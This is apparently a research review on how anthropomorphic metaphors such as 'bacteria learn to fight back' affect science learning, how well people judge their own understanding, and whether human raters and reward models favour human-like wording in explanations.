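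Purpose-based or human-like wording also doesn't reliably mark a weak answer. *Developing Student Expertise in Evolution*, which analyses students' representations of evolution, found that such wording could appear alongside any number of correct key ideas and did not by itself track expertise. In *Student-Generated Questions as Opportunities for Sensemaking in Undergraduate Biology* (2026), a student called Layla wrote that dandelion seeds evolved their parachutes "so that the seeds could disperse to greater distances". Someone looking only for purposes would have flagged her answer, although she also wrote that the trait came from a mutation and that the offspring would probably inherit it.

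The recordings of lecturers are even weaker evidence of a cause, because they include no measure of belief. Comparing the students of different lecturers would not help much, because Betz and colleagues found no significant difference between lecturers at the same university in how much of this language they used overall. To test for a cause, researchers would have to change the wording themselves, as Legare and Ganea did with children.

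### Tired wood

Teachers may use anthropomorphic metaphors because they don't know the literal explanation, or because they know it but choose simpler words for a beginner. Tempelmann, Sowula and Cacchione (2024), in *Intentional water and tired wood*, tried to separate these reasons by asking 50 trainee primary teachers in Switzerland to explain the same thing in writing twice, once for a pupil in first or sixth grade and once for a science expert in an exam. The trainees had finished their science courses but had only just begun to study how to teach science. Before writing, each read a short textbook-style passage about what happens either when a rubber ball and a ball of clay hit the ground or when someone holds a lighter to dry and wet wood.

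Trainees who did not know the science would be expected to use intuitive language with both pupils and experts, while those adapting to their reader would use it only with pupils. The researchers counted human-like descriptions and purposes wrongly given to objects, and found an average of 1.86 such expressions in explanations for pupils, compared with 0.24 in those for experts. Most were human-like descriptions. One trainee wrote that wet wood is "already tired" by the time it has dried out, and another that the water in the wood "wants to get out and evaporate".

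Of the 50 trainees, 29 used such language only with the pupil, 10 used it with the expert (8 of them also with the pupil), and 11 did not use it. Tempelmann and colleagues conclude that most of those who used it were adapting to the listener, probably without thinking about it, and that a substantial minority lacked knowledge.

Both conclusions are plausible, but the method cannot establish either for a particular trainee. Someone who has just read a textbook passage can repeat its vocabulary to an examiner without understanding it, and someone who uses a metaphor with an expert may understand the science well, as scientists do when they tell one another that a cancer gene "aims" at an advantage. In earlier, smaller studies of practising teachers, kindergarten teachers in Greece seemed to use anthropomorphic language because they lacked knowledge, while secondary teachers in Germany seemed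 to use it without noticing.

If most teachers are adapting to the listener, the metaphor goes mainly to the people least able to translate it into literal terms. The trainees rarely helped with this, and only 3 of the 93 expressions they wrote for pupils came with any sign that the wording was figurative. They also used about as many of these expressions for a twelve-year-old as for a six-year-old, so they were not adjusting closely to what the pupil might know.

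Children may not be looking for anthropomorphic explanations. Adler and colleagues describe a study of preschool biology lessons in which children seldom introduced human-like talk themselves and sometimes rejected it when a teacher did.

### From "learn" to the wrong survivors

A metaphor creates or strengthens a misconception when a student reasons from it. *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection* (Kelemen et al., 2014) points out that students are right to think that useful traits matter in evolution, but wrong to believe that individuals transform themselves through effort within a lifetime. The population changes because some members survive and reproduce more than others. The word "learn" can lead a student into this mistake by a series of reasonable steps, for example if a sixteen-year-old reads that bacteria "learn to fight back", with nothing to mark it as a metaphor,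 and takes it literally.

1. People learn from experience, so she assumes that the bacteria had no resistance until they met the antibiotic. In the literal account, the useful mutations were already there by chance.
2. A person who learns to swim is the same person afterwards, with a new ability. She therefore pictures a vulnerable bacterium turning into a resistant one. In the literal account, the vulnerable bacterium dies.
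3. All the bacteria faced the same drug with the same reason to resist it, so she assumes that they all learned, much as the children in Emmons and Kelemen's study assumed that all members of a species share a useful trait. In the literal account, only a few cells could resist.
4. If any bacteria die, she needs a reason why others did not. Learners differ in how much practice they have had, so she decides that the survivors are those that had enough time with the drug to learn.

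A learner may think that bacteria become resistant by learning to survive an antibiotic. Suppose she is shown a dish of a million bacteria that have never been exposed to the drug, ten of which carry a mutation that protects them. Someone adds enough of the drug to kill all the others and asks her which bacteria will be alive tomorrow. The answer is the ten and any offspring they have had. She has no reason to choose them, because in her account no bacterium has yet had a chance to learn. She might say that all the bacteria will die because the drug came too suddenly, or that the survivors could be any cells that happened to learn fast enough.

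Her account also fails a laboratory test. Microbiologists can grow bacteria into separate colonies on a dish, press a cloth onto it, and use the cloth to stamp the same pattern of colonies onto several new dishes that contain the drug. If a few colonies were resistant from the start, survivors should appear in the same places on every dish, but there would be no reason for the places to match if each colony had to learn after it reached the drug.

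A student who believes that bacteria learn to resist antibiotics should expect their offspring to be vulnerable again, just as children have to learn to swim even if their parents can. To explain why resistance lasts, she has to add a second false belief, that bacteria pass on what they have learned.

No experiment has followed students through all these steps, and a student can stop at any of them. She may also have held the mistaken belief already. Goal-directed explanations work well for people, who do exercise in order to get bigger muscles. *Self-regulatory and metacognitive instruction regarding student conceptions* contrasts that example with the mistaken claim that a virus "mutated in order to become more contagious". In Switzerland, many of the pre-university students surveyed in *Diagnostic of students' misconceptions using the Biological Concepts Instrument (BCI)* treated need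 as a reason for evolutionary change, and most underestimated the role of chance, despite intensive biology teaching. For students like these, the word "learn" would strengthen an existing belief more than create a new one.

The mistaken belief that bacteria learn to resist antibiotics is hard to notice because many of its predictions are correct. A student who holds it will rightly expect resistance to spread when doctors prescribe an antibiotic too often, and the drug to work less well after years of use. She could answer exam questions on both correctly, and her teacher would discover the mistake only by asking which bacteria survived and whether they were resistant before they were exposed to the drug.

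## Why do the studies disagree, and what makes the difference?

Experiments on human-like framing have found benefits, harm and no effect, partly because researchers in separate fields have studied different things. The two meta-analyses that found benefits pooled experiments on multimedia lessons and left out several studies of children's books and videos that found harm, so we can't use their averages to estimate how often harm occurs. Menendez and colleagues, who pointed out this gap, ran an experiment that could have shown either benefit or harm.

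### A virus that "hopes" and "wants"

The researchers recruited 235 American children aged five to eight, 220 of whom finished the study. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had any results. They randomly assigned each child one of three picture books. In all three, a child called Sam catches COVID-19 from a man who coughs in a shop, and later recovers.

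The realistic book followed the virus into Sam's lungs, where it attached to cells and made copies of itself. It explained why Sam didn't feel ill until days later, how the immune system destroyed the virus, and why masks, vaccines, handwashing and meeting outdoors protect people. The anthropomorphic book gave the same information, but its virus had a face and limbs, stole energy, flew out of the body and hoped to get into other people. The control book showed the cough, the illness and the recovery without mentioning viruses, and recommended the same precautions without explaining them.

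Each child answered questions about COVID-19 on a video call, then read the book on screen with a caregiver. Families received a printed copy and read it four or five more times on average. About five weeks after the first call, the children answered the questions again, along with ten about "Tacio", a virus the researchers had made up to test whether the children could apply what they had learned.

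Children who had read either the realistic or the anthropomorphic book got an average of 16.7 out of 26 questions right, compared with 13.5 for the control group. Both books helped older children more than younger ones. On the Tacio questions, the averages were 6.4 for the realistic book, 6.1 for the anthropomorphic book and 5.0 for the control group.

The experiment by Menendez and colleagues makes a large benefit or harm from anthropomorphism unlikely, but it could have missed a small one. They used Bayesian methods, which estimate what sizes of effect are plausible given the data. The plausible values for the difference between the realistic and anthropomorphic books lay on both sides of zero, and they concluded that anthropomorphism did not affect learning. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a rough calculation from the two groups' scores suggests the true difference could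 be as large as one question in either direction. This is about a third of a standard deviation here, close to the average gain in retention that the meta-analyses found for emotional design. The test also measured learning imprecisely, because children who did well on some questions often did no better on others.

Families neither enjoyed the anthropomorphic book more nor read it more often, though the researchers had expected both. Caregivers rated their children's enjoyment at 3.6 out of 5 for the anthropomorphic book and 3.7 for the realistic one.

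The only clear difference between the two books was in how much children feared viruses. On a scale from 1 (not scared) to 3 (very scared), children averaged 1.57 after the anthropomorphic book and 1.86 after the realistic one. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because adults in earlier studies found viruses more dangerous when a text gave them human qualities. One of those texts compared viruses to "well-trained assassins", whereas the virus in the children's book was cute and smiled. A parent might choose the anthropomorphic book just to keep a child less afraid, though the study did not check whether calmer children were less careful about washing their hands.

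The anthropomorphic book also didn't seem to make children think that viruses are like people or animals. Seven questions tested this, including whether a virus can breathe, feel pain or try to make someone sick. In an unplanned analysis, Menendez and colleagues found that children who had read either virus book said yes less often than before, and less often than the control group. In all three groups, more children than before correctly said that a virus cannot move by itself, even though one group had spent a month with a book in which a virus flew. The researchers don't list an improvement in any group on whether a virus can *try* to make someone sick, the question closest to "wants", but they found little sign that answers to any question got worse.

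Caregivers may deserve some of the credit. Menendez and colleagues suspect that many of them explained that the virus did not really want anything. A child reading such a book alone would not hear that correction. Nearly half of the caregivers had a master's degree or higher, so they were probably better able than most to give it. The researchers recorded the first readings but have not yet analysed what the adults said.

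### Adults reading about science

McGellin, Grand and Sullivan (2021), in *Stop avoiding the inevitable*, compared anthropomorphic and plain science writing with 174 adult readers. They measured readers' knowledge, understanding, confidence and sense of connection to the material. Readers' knowledge improved whichever version they read. Understanding and enjoyment did not differ between the versions, and the anthropomorphic version did not lead to more anthropomorphic thinking.

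McGellin and colleagues highlight that readers of the anthropomorphic text tended to use more vivid examples and fewer generalisations. They call the technique evocative but potentially distracting, and conclude that writers should feel free to use it where it suits the topic and audience.

The shortage of generalisations may matter more than this conclusion suggests. To understand antibiotic resistance, a reader needs a general rule about which members of a population survive. A reader who remembers one brave bacterium but not the rule hasn't understood resistance, even if she believes nothing false.

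### Age, pictures and the choice of questions

Four of the studies tested human-like books or articles and also looked for human-like beliefs afterwards.

| Study | Readers | What was human-like | Learning | Human-like beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganea and colleagues | Aged 3–5 | Words, pictures or both | Fewer facts when both were human-like | More common after human-like words |
| Geerdts and colleagues | Aged 3–5 | Words, pictures or both | No harm and some gain, mainly from pictures | No more common |
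| Menendez and colleagues | Aged 5–8 | Words and pictures together | No clear difference | No more common |
| McGellin and colleagues | Adults | Words | No clear difference | No more common |

Age does not seem to explain the disagreement. The only harm in the table is to preschoolers, but Geerdts and colleagues found no harm in children of the same age, who heard stories about how camouflage protects frogs, butterflies and birds. The youngest children were also not always the most affected. In the first experiment by Ganea and colleagues, human-like wording raised acceptance of human traits by 9 percentage points among three-year-olds, 16 among four-year-olds and 23 among five-year-olds, although the differences between ages could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 study, age made no difference to how the anthropomorphic book compared with the realistic one.

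The two preschool studies may disagree partly by chance. Geerdts and colleagues divided 48 children among four kinds of book, so only about 24 heard human-like wording and 24 heard factual wording. A comparison that small has about a 50% chance of missing an effect as large as the one Ganea and colleagues found.

Pictures seem safer than words, both in Ganea and colleagues' results and in the camouflage study, where the gains came mainly from pictures. This helps explain why research on faces in diagrams looks so favourable. It cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the COVID-19 book used human-like words throughout and did no measurable harm.

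The choice of questions explains more of the disagreement. In Ganea and colleagues' first experiment, the harm appeared only in answers to the questions about human traits, so a test of facts alone would have missed it. Most experiments with faces on diagrams measured recall and transfer but not whether learners had picked up a false belief.

The studies also differed in what they asked children and when. Ganea and colleagues asked, minutes after the story, about things the animals had done in it. Geerdts and colleagues asked more general questions, such as whether people, animals and objects can think or feel happy. Menendez and colleagues waited more than a month, by which time the children had reread the book several times with an adult. A belief that appears straight after a story may fade within a month, or a parent may correct it, so the results of Ganea and Menendez could both be right.

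### When the metaphor repeats the common mistake

Menendez and colleagues suggest that the topic also matters. In the experiment by Legare and her colleagues, the stories that did harm were about animals that wanted to change, which is a common mistake about evolution.

Children make two opposite mistakes about viruses and other germs. Some treat them as inert specks, like dirt, and think a germy knife should be wiped with a napkin, not put in boiling water. Others treat a virus as a tiny animal that grows and moves about. Saying that a virus "wants" to get into a cell makes it sound much more like a tiny animal than a speck of dirt.

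The flying virus did not convince more children that viruses move by themselves, so the direction of the metaphor can't be all that matters. Apart from help from caregivers, the most likely reason is that the book did not depend on the metaphor. It explained how the virus spreads, replicates and meets the immune system, and it gave the same information about how viruses differ from animals as the realistic book. The evolution stories about desire did depend on the metaphor, because they used the animals' wish as the explanation.

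A metaphor that repeats a common mistake is therefore probably most dangerous when the explanation leaves out the real cause, as "The bacteria learn to fight back" does. The COVID-19 book gave the cause.

This explanation fits the results better than age or pictures do, but it rests on comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, including the children's ages and who read to them. A direct test would give three groups of learners texts on the same topic. The first group would read only that bacteria "learn", the second would read the same sentence followed by the literal cause, and the third would read only the literal cause. If the explanation is right, the first group should do worst on questions about which bacteria survive, and the other two should do about equally well.

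### What teachers can do

A teacher can keep a metaphor but tell students that it is one, explain what its parts stand for, and point out where it fails. If she has said that bacteria "learn" to resist antibiotics, she can explain that the learner is the whole population, not any one cell, and that its improvement is the growing share of cells that can survive the drug. The metaphor fails for individual cells, because none of them learned anything.

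Most of the evidence for these precautions comes from research on analogies, which also explain something unfamiliar through something familiar. *Teaching by Analogy* (Gray and Holyoak, 2021) describes an early experiment that shows why it helps to point out a comparison. Students had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of students thought of this unaided. Among those who had first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads, about 40% did, and another 30% did once the researchers hinted that the story might help.

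Many of these students missed a useful comparison until somebody pointed it out. With an anthropomorphic metaphor, the worry is more often that a student will notice the comparison and take it literally, which this experiment did not test. None of the experiments described here compared "the bacteria learned" with "it is as if the bacteria learned". It is reasonable to mark a metaphor, since doing so adds only two or three words, but there is little reason to expect those words to help much unless the literal explanation follows.

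More direct evidence supports explaining what the parts stand for. Matlen, Vosniadou and colleagues (2011), in *Enhancing the Comprehension of Science Text through Visual Analogies*, gave 72 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils a text on volcanoes, mountains and the movement of the earth's plates. The text compared the earth's layers to those of a peach and the currents beneath its surface to water boiling in a pot. Some pupils saw pictures of both sides of each comparison, such as the peach and the earth, while the rest saw only the earth. A day later, those who had seen both scored 86% on matching the corresponding parts and saying how they were alike, compared with 71% for the others. They also did better overall on that day's test, which included new questions such as what would happen if the earth's core stopped producing heat. But they had seen twice as many pictures, which may have helped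 in some other way.

Textbooks often leave this work to the reader. Matlen and colleagues examined six and found pictures for only about a third of the analogies, and most of those pictures showed only the thing being explained. Jennifer Wiley makes a similar complaint about geoscience textbooks, one of which compares a continental glacier to honey poured onto a plate without explaining the comparison. Her fuller version explains that honey is too weak to stand in a narrow column, so it flows outwards in every direction.

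Gray and Holyoak write that analogies tend to help people who already know something about the subject, but that some studies found they harmed weaker students. They recommend using a comparison that students already understand well and making it easy to follow. BOLD's *How can analogies promote learning?*, an article about their advice, adds that younger pupils need the most guidance because they are more likely to focus on superficial similarities.

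Gray and Holyoak also advise teachers to recognise where an analogy stops working. Biology teachers often compare a cell to a restaurant kitchen, in which the cooks are the structures that make proteins and the dishes are the proteins. Kitchens do not reproduce by splitting in two, as cells do, but the comparison is still useful if the teacher knows this. The best support for spelling out such failures comes from research on refutation texts, which state a common mistake, say it is wrong and give the correct account. A meta-analysis by Schroeder and Kucera (2022) found that these texts help people learn.

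In a 2026 experiment at Boston University, Elgamal, Brown and Kelemen, in *Explaining “Why” Matters*, tested whether it also helps to explain where a mistake comes from. They gave 127 American elementary school teachers an online course on natural selection. Every teacher watched an animated story in which an invented species evolves thinner noses, because the animals with thinner noses get more food and have more young. The groups then watched different videos:

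- The control group saw about three minutes of accurate information, with a general warning that students often get natural selection wrong.
- The correction group saw a ten-minute video with the same information, plus examples of purpose-based mistakes and why each was wrong.
- The explanation group saw everything the correction group saw, plus seven minutes on why people make such mistakes. The video explained that from early childhood we tend to see purposes everywhere, so an explanation that cites a purpose can feel right when it is false.

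All three groups improved about equally when they had to explain how another invented animal had changed. The share of teachers who expressed a misconception fell from 59% to 24%, and the share who gave an accurate explanation rose from 32% to 71%. The story alone may have been enough to produce this improvement.

A harder test asked 15 multiple-choice questions about finches and lizards. Average scores rose from 8.0 to 9.1 in the control group, from 7.3 to 9.5 in the correction group and from 7.9 to 10.7 in the explanation group. After allowing for the teachers' earlier scores, Elgamal and colleagues found that the explanation group scored 1.7 questions higher than the control group, a difference chance would rarely produce. The correction group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. The results suggest that correcting mistakes *and* explaining where they come from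 worked better than doing neither, but they do not establish that the explanation adds anything to the corrections.

The explanation group also spent much longer on the subject. Elgamal and colleagues doubt that the extra time was responsible, since it should have raised scores on the easier test as well. Their argument is weakened by the fact that the easier test only recorded whether each teacher had a misconception and whether she gave an accurate explanation, so it could have missed smaller improvements. The teachers took both tests immediately after the course, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later.

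The course dealt with purpose-based mistakes, not metaphors. A teacher could still apply it by telling a class that "the bacteria learn" feels like a good explanation because we are used to explaining what people do. But she would first have to know the literal explanation, and most of these teachers did not know it before the course.

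## Can people tell whether an explanation has taught them anything?

People often misjudge how much they have understood. Researchers have tested this by asking readers how well they think they understood something (perceived comprehension) and then testing them on it (actual comprehension), and the two often differ. This matters when raters compare two AI answers, because they report an impression and take no test, so the answer they prefer may not be the one that taught them more.

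Most of these experiments used metaphors and analogies unrelated to human wishes or thoughts, and some used no figurative language at all. They are evidence about how far to trust people's impressions of explanations in general.

### A coin spinning in the air

Meinsma, Reijnierse and Cramer (2026), in *Like a coin spinning in the air*, gave a 162-word news article about a new quantum computer to 1,167 adults, a sample that closely matched the Dutch population. One group read only the article. The other two groups also read a paragraph of about 75 words explaining either superposition, in which a particle is in several states at once until somebody measures it, or entanglement, in which measuring one particle affects another, however far away it is. One group's paragraph explained the idea plainly, while the other's used a metaphor, comparing superposition to a coin spinning in the air and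 entanglement to a pair of dice.

Everyone then rated how well they understood the article, how sure they were that they could answer questions about it, and how confused they felt. Finally, they described the quantum idea in their own words, and the researchers scored each description out of four.

| What people read | Perceived comprehension (1–7) | Actual comprehension (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 4.58 | 0.19 |
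| Article with plain explanation | 4.26 | 0.62 |
| Article with metaphor | 4.29 | 0.49 |

People who read an explanation knew more about the idea but felt they had understood less. The metaphor did no better than the plain explanation on either measure, and its lower score for actual comprehension could be due to chance.

Meinsma suggests in an article from Leiden University (2026) that an explanation probably makes people aware of how strange and complex quantum physics is. Someone who reads only that the Netherlands is getting a quantum computer has little to be confused about. The extra paragraph also made the article nearly 50% longer, and length alone can make a text seem harder.

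Readers rated their understanding of the whole article, but the test covered only the quantum idea, so the result is less paradoxical than it looks. People who read the short version may have been right that they understood it, since it was an easy piece of news. Meinsma and colleagues recommend that future studies measure both rated and tested comprehension of the same material. Readers also learned little. Even the best group averaged well under one point out of four, and only about 13% of those who read a metaphor used it in their own description.

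The experiment still shows that a rater could go wrong by picking the version readers felt they understood best, because that version explained nothing. Meinsma and colleagues even advise journalists to leave out the quantum explanation if they want readers to feel that they understood an article.

The coin and dice metaphors were not anthropomorphic, though some of the other candidates came closer. Before the experiment, the researchers asked Dutch quantum experts to rate five ChatGPT-written metaphors for each idea. The list for entanglement included a telepathic twin and two perfectly synchronized dancers, but the ten experts who judged that list rated both as less accurate than the dice. The experiment therefore can't show whether an explanation in which a particle "knows" what its partner is doing would have felt clearer to readers.

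### Metaphors that feel clearer

Metaphors sometimes make people feel they understand more. Meinsma and colleagues contrast their own result with that of Reijnierse and colleagues (2025), who tested 510 British adults on Wikipedia-style entries. Each person read about 220 words on the greenhouse effect, the carbon footprint or greenwashing (misleading advertising about a company's environmental record). One version was literal. Another extended the metaphor in the term, for example by comparing extra greenhouse gases to extra insulation on a garden greenhouse. A third mixed unrelated metaphors, such as a blanket and an orchestra.

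Readers of the single extended metaphor rated their comprehension at 5.44 out of 7, compared with 5.02 for readers of the literal version, and found the text easier. But they did no better on the test, filling in 3.1 of five blanks correctly, compared with 3.3 for readers of the literal version, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed metaphors did not significantly raise perceived comprehension. Across all the versions, readers who felt they had understood more did not score noticeably higher.

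This comparison is fairer than the Dutch one in one respect, because all three versions were about equally long and gave the same information. But its test may have slightly favoured the literal text, since the blanks were in literal sentences, such as one about gases that absorb heat. Filling in blanks also tests fairly shallow comprehension, so the extended metaphor may have helped with deeper understanding that the test missed.

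It isn't clear why metaphor raised perceived comprehension in the British experiment and not in the Dutch one. The British readers already knew a good deal about the environment, and the metaphors took up about half of each entry. The Dutch readers read a single comparison in a single paragraph, on a subject few of them knew.

Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley found both patterns with the same analogies. In *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?*, they showed 37 statements from a popular geology textbook to 61 students who had never studied geology at college. Half saw the statements with brief analogies, such as that magma rises through solid rock because it is less dense, "like oil rises above vinegar in salad dressing". The others saw the statements without analogies. Students rated how likely they were to understand a short text about each concept, on a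 scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.45 with analogies and 2.96 without, and no statement had a lower average rating with its analogy than without it.

The researchers then put the same statements back into textbook passages of around 1,000 words and gave them to 54 other students. This time the students predicted how many of five questions they would get right on each passage, then answered them. The analogies no longer raised their predictions, and they did not improve test scores. On two of the six topics, scores were somewhat lower with analogies. Both groups overestimated their scores, by an average of 1.2 questions out of five.

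Griffin and colleagues suggest that comparing geology to a familiar object such as salad dressing makes the geology seem familiar too, and that the other material in a long passage overwhelms this effect. This would also fit the British result, where the metaphors filled half of a short text. The two geology experiments also differed in another way, though. In the first, students predicted how well they would understand a text they had not yet read. AI answers vary in length, but a three- or four-sentence explanation of antibiotic resistance is much closer to a single statement than to a textbook passage. If length explains the results, familiar comparisons are most likely to produce false confidence when answers are short.

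### Two ways to be overconfident

Overconfidence is the gap between the score people expect and their actual score, so it can grow when scores fall even if confidence stays the same. If a student expects to get four out of five questions right with or without an analogy, and the analogy lowers her score from three to two, her overconfidence doubles from one question to two.

In the best-known study of this problem, *Reading an Analogy Can Cause the Illusion of Comprehension*, Jaeger and Wiley (2015) gave students a text on the greenhouse effect. Some students' text also compared the atmosphere to a car parked in the sun, with its windows rolled up or down. Both groups overestimated their understanding, and the group that read the comparison did so more. But that group also scored lower on the test, and Griffin and colleagues, who include Wiley, attribute the extra overconfidence mostly to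 the lower scores.

The title can therefore be misleading. The students understood less with the car and failed to notice, but they did not clearly feel that they understood more. This is just as bad for a rating, because a rater in the same position would give the worse text about the same mark as the better one.

*When Analogies Harm* (Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018) later examined a different skill, knowing which topics one has understood better than others. Students rely on this skill when they decide what to study again. In the study, students read five or six science texts, predicted their test score on each, and then took the tests. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each student's predictions and scores. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the scores, and 0 means they were no guide at all. A student who expects to do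 best on lightning and worst on eyesight, and then does the reverse, has a negative correlation. In earlier studies of this kind, the average was only about 0.27.

The students also described how they had made their predictions. Some relied on superficial signs, such as how interesting the text was or how much of it they could remember. Others considered whether they could explain the process it described. The analogies affected the two groups very differently.

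| Basis for predictions | First experiment (83 students): without, with analogies | Second experiment (98 students): without, with analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial signs | 0.20, −0.13 | 0.19, −0.12 |
| Whether they could explain it | 0.19, 0.36 | 0.21, 0.35 |

Over 60% of the students relied on superficial signs. When the text included analogies, their predictions were no longer useful, which suggests that they could no longer tell which topics they had understood. Wiley and colleagues point out that a negative correlation means students do worst on the topics they feel surest of, but neither average correlation here is far enough below zero to establish that.

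In the second experiment, analogies *improved* learning. Students who read them answered about 2.6 of five questions correctly, compared with 2.2 for the others, but their average prediction hardly changed. They had learned more without noticing, and most of them were worse at telling which topics they knew better.

These students had chosen their own way of judging, so those who thought about explaining may have differed in other ways. In a third experiment, the researchers therefore assigned the method at random to 100 students, who all read texts with analogies. Half were asked to consider things like ease, interest and familiarity, and the other half to consider things like whether they could explain the process to a friend. The average correlation was 0.06 in the first group and 0.34 in the second. The advantage was not significant on two other measures of accuracy, but it fits the earlier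 results. Raters who ask themselves whether they could explain the subject may judge an answer better than raters who go by how it reads. But 0.34 is a weak correlation, so many of their judgements would still be wrong.

### Hard classes and smooth lectures

Classroom experiments have found larger gaps between how much students feel they have learned and how much they have actually learned. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. In the active classes, students worked on problems together before the instructor explained the solutions. In the passive classes, an experienced and highly rated instructor lectured. Students were randomly assigned to one type of class or the other, with the same material and handouts, and the instructor did not try to persuade them that either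 method was better.

The 149 students scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on a test after active classes than after lectures, but rated their own learning about half a standard deviation lower. After the lectures, they agreed more strongly with statements such as "I enjoyed this lecture" and "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture", according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. When the researchers repeated the experiment the next semester, they got the same result.

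A likely reason is that students who struggle with a problem notice what they do not know, while a clear lecture gives them few chances to find out. The Dutch readers may have had a similar experience when they first met superposition. In both experiments, the version that taught more made people more aware of the difficulties.

Students can apparently learn to allow for this. The Teaching Professor, a publication for college teachers, reports that when the researchers showed the findings to 17 of the students in interviews, 14 said the results would affect how they studied. But the students were only describing what they intended to do, and all of them were science students at Harvard.

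A lecturer's manner can also change how much students think they have learned. In *Appearances can be deceiving*, Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) showed students a video of about a minute on why calico cats are nearly always female. In one version, the speaker stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, the same speaker slumped, looked away and read the same script haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version predicted they would remember about half of the content, and those who saw the awkward one predicted about a quarter, but both groups remembered about a quarter.

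The students with the bad lecturer judged their learning more accurately, but BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) warns against drawing practical lessons from such a short video. Over a whole term, students might stop listening to an awkward lecturer or stop coming. Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The effect of instructor fluency on students’ perceptions of instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues), students who watched a 22-minute lecture rated the fluent instructor more highly but were not more confident overall in what they had learned, and test scores did not consistently differ. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning* (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues) found the original pattern again. But *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*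 (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020) reports that fluency can affect both how much students learn and how much they think they learn.

The lecturer's manner changed but the explanation of the cats stayed the same, so a fluent lecturer is more like an AI with an engaging, human-like tone than like an anthropomorphic metaphor. If friendly, confident delivery makes readers feel they have learned more, the metaphors in a chatty answer may contribute nothing to its high ratings.

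### Experts in a hurry

Raters also judge whether an answer is correct, and many work quickly. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested how hurrying affects experts by asking chemists, physicists and earth scientists at leading American universities to judge whether explanations were true or false. Some were teleological explanations that science rejects, such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Trees release oxygen as a by-product of making sugar, and microbes were releasing it in the same way long before animals existed.

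Scientists who had only about three seconds for each sentence accepted more false purpose-based explanations than scientists who could take their time. The rushed scientists were still highly accurate on other true and false statements, so they were not guessing at random. They also accepted fewer of the false explanations than college students did. Kelemen and her colleagues conclude that scientific training teaches people to override a preference for purposes without removing it, and that overriding it takes time. Betz and colleagues cite an experiment in which biology professors were slow to confirm that plants are alive, which suggests something similar.

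If hurried scientists make this mistake, hurried raters probably do too, especially since most know less about the subject. A rater who reads that bacteria "mutated in order to survive" may accept it for the same reason the scientists accepted the claim about trees. Choosing raters with biology degrees would help, but might not be enough if they have to rate hundreds of answers a day.

The scientists' task was still quite different from what raters do. Few raters have as little as three seconds per sentence, and nobody knows how much of the effect would remain if they had a minute for a whole answer. The scientists also judged one sentence at a time, while a rater usually sees two answers together. Most people in the experiments on perceived comprehension also saw only one version of a text. Seeing both might make raters more accurate, because a literal answer that mentions chance mutations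 can alert them that the metaphorical answer left these out. It might also make them less accurate, because the literal answer may look dull or difficult next to a livelier one.

### Would human-like wording have the same effect?

The experiments on perceived comprehension show that a text can make people feel they have learned more when they haven't, or feel they have learned less when they have in fact learned more. They don't show which effect an anthropomorphic metaphor would have. McGellin and colleagues measured readers' confidence as well as their knowledge, which few studies of anthropomorphic wording do, but theirs is a single experiment.

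Anthropomorphic metaphors plausibly raise perceived comprehension. If a familiar comparison makes a difficult subject feel familiar, a comparison with people should do so especially well, because readers know more about wanting and learning than about objects such as salad dressing. Griffin and colleagues connect their findings to a well-known illusion in which people think they understand how a toilet or a sewing machine works, then lower their estimate when asked to write out an explanation. Most people would probably also struggle to explain what happens in someone's head when they learn, but reading "the bacteria learn to fight back" doesn't prompt them to try.

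The literal explanation of resistance might have the opposite effect, as the quantum explanations did. Readers have to keep track of chance mutations, deaths and a changing population, and a newcomer might finish it with more knowledge and less confidence. But the Dutch experiment gives a reason for doubt, since its metaphors left readers feeling no surer than the plain explanations did. Many adults might also see at once that bacteria can't learn, and trust the metaphor less as a result.

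Asking raters whether they could explain the subject to a friend would help only partly. The question exposes gaps in understanding, which is why it worked better than judging by interest or ease, but a misconception may not leave a gap. Someone who believes that bacteria learn to resist a drug can explain resistance to a friend in one sentence, without hesitating, and both may feel they understand it. Only a test question, such as which bacteria in a dish would survive the drug, would expose the mistake.

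## Do raters and reward models favour human-like language?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether raters or reward models favour anthropomorphic metaphors about the subject of an explanation. Researchers have measured preferences for related features, including how human an AI sounds and how much jargon it uses. Those results give some idea of what a direct test might find, but they are mixed.

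Reward models can favour a particular turn of phrase. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tested four reward models on pairs of sentences that were identical except that one had a clause beginning with "rather than". All four scored the sentence with the clause higher, and the clause's extra length and tone did not fully explain the difference. Human raters also tended to choose answers containing "rather than", and did so more consistently than AI judges. Clauses that annoyed at least one reader raised the reward models' scores the most.

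The phrase "rather than" does not attribute a mind to anything. The goblins that OpenAI traced to a reward are closer to anthropomorphic language because they appeared in metaphors, but a metaphor can mention a goblin without attributing wishes to atoms or bacteria.

### "She said" or "it said"?

The largest study of human-like language in AI answers is about tone. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, built a score called HumT, which estimates how much a text sounds like something a person said. They put "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of the text and used GPT-2, an old and small language model, to calculate how probable each combination was. The score is the logarithm of a ratio:

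HumT = log [ P("he said" or "she said" + text) ÷ P("it said" + text) ]

A HumT score is above zero when the text fits a human speaker better than "it", and below zero when the reverse is true. "Hello!" scores above zero, while computer code scores below. HumT uses only the first 300 characters (about 50 words) of an answer.

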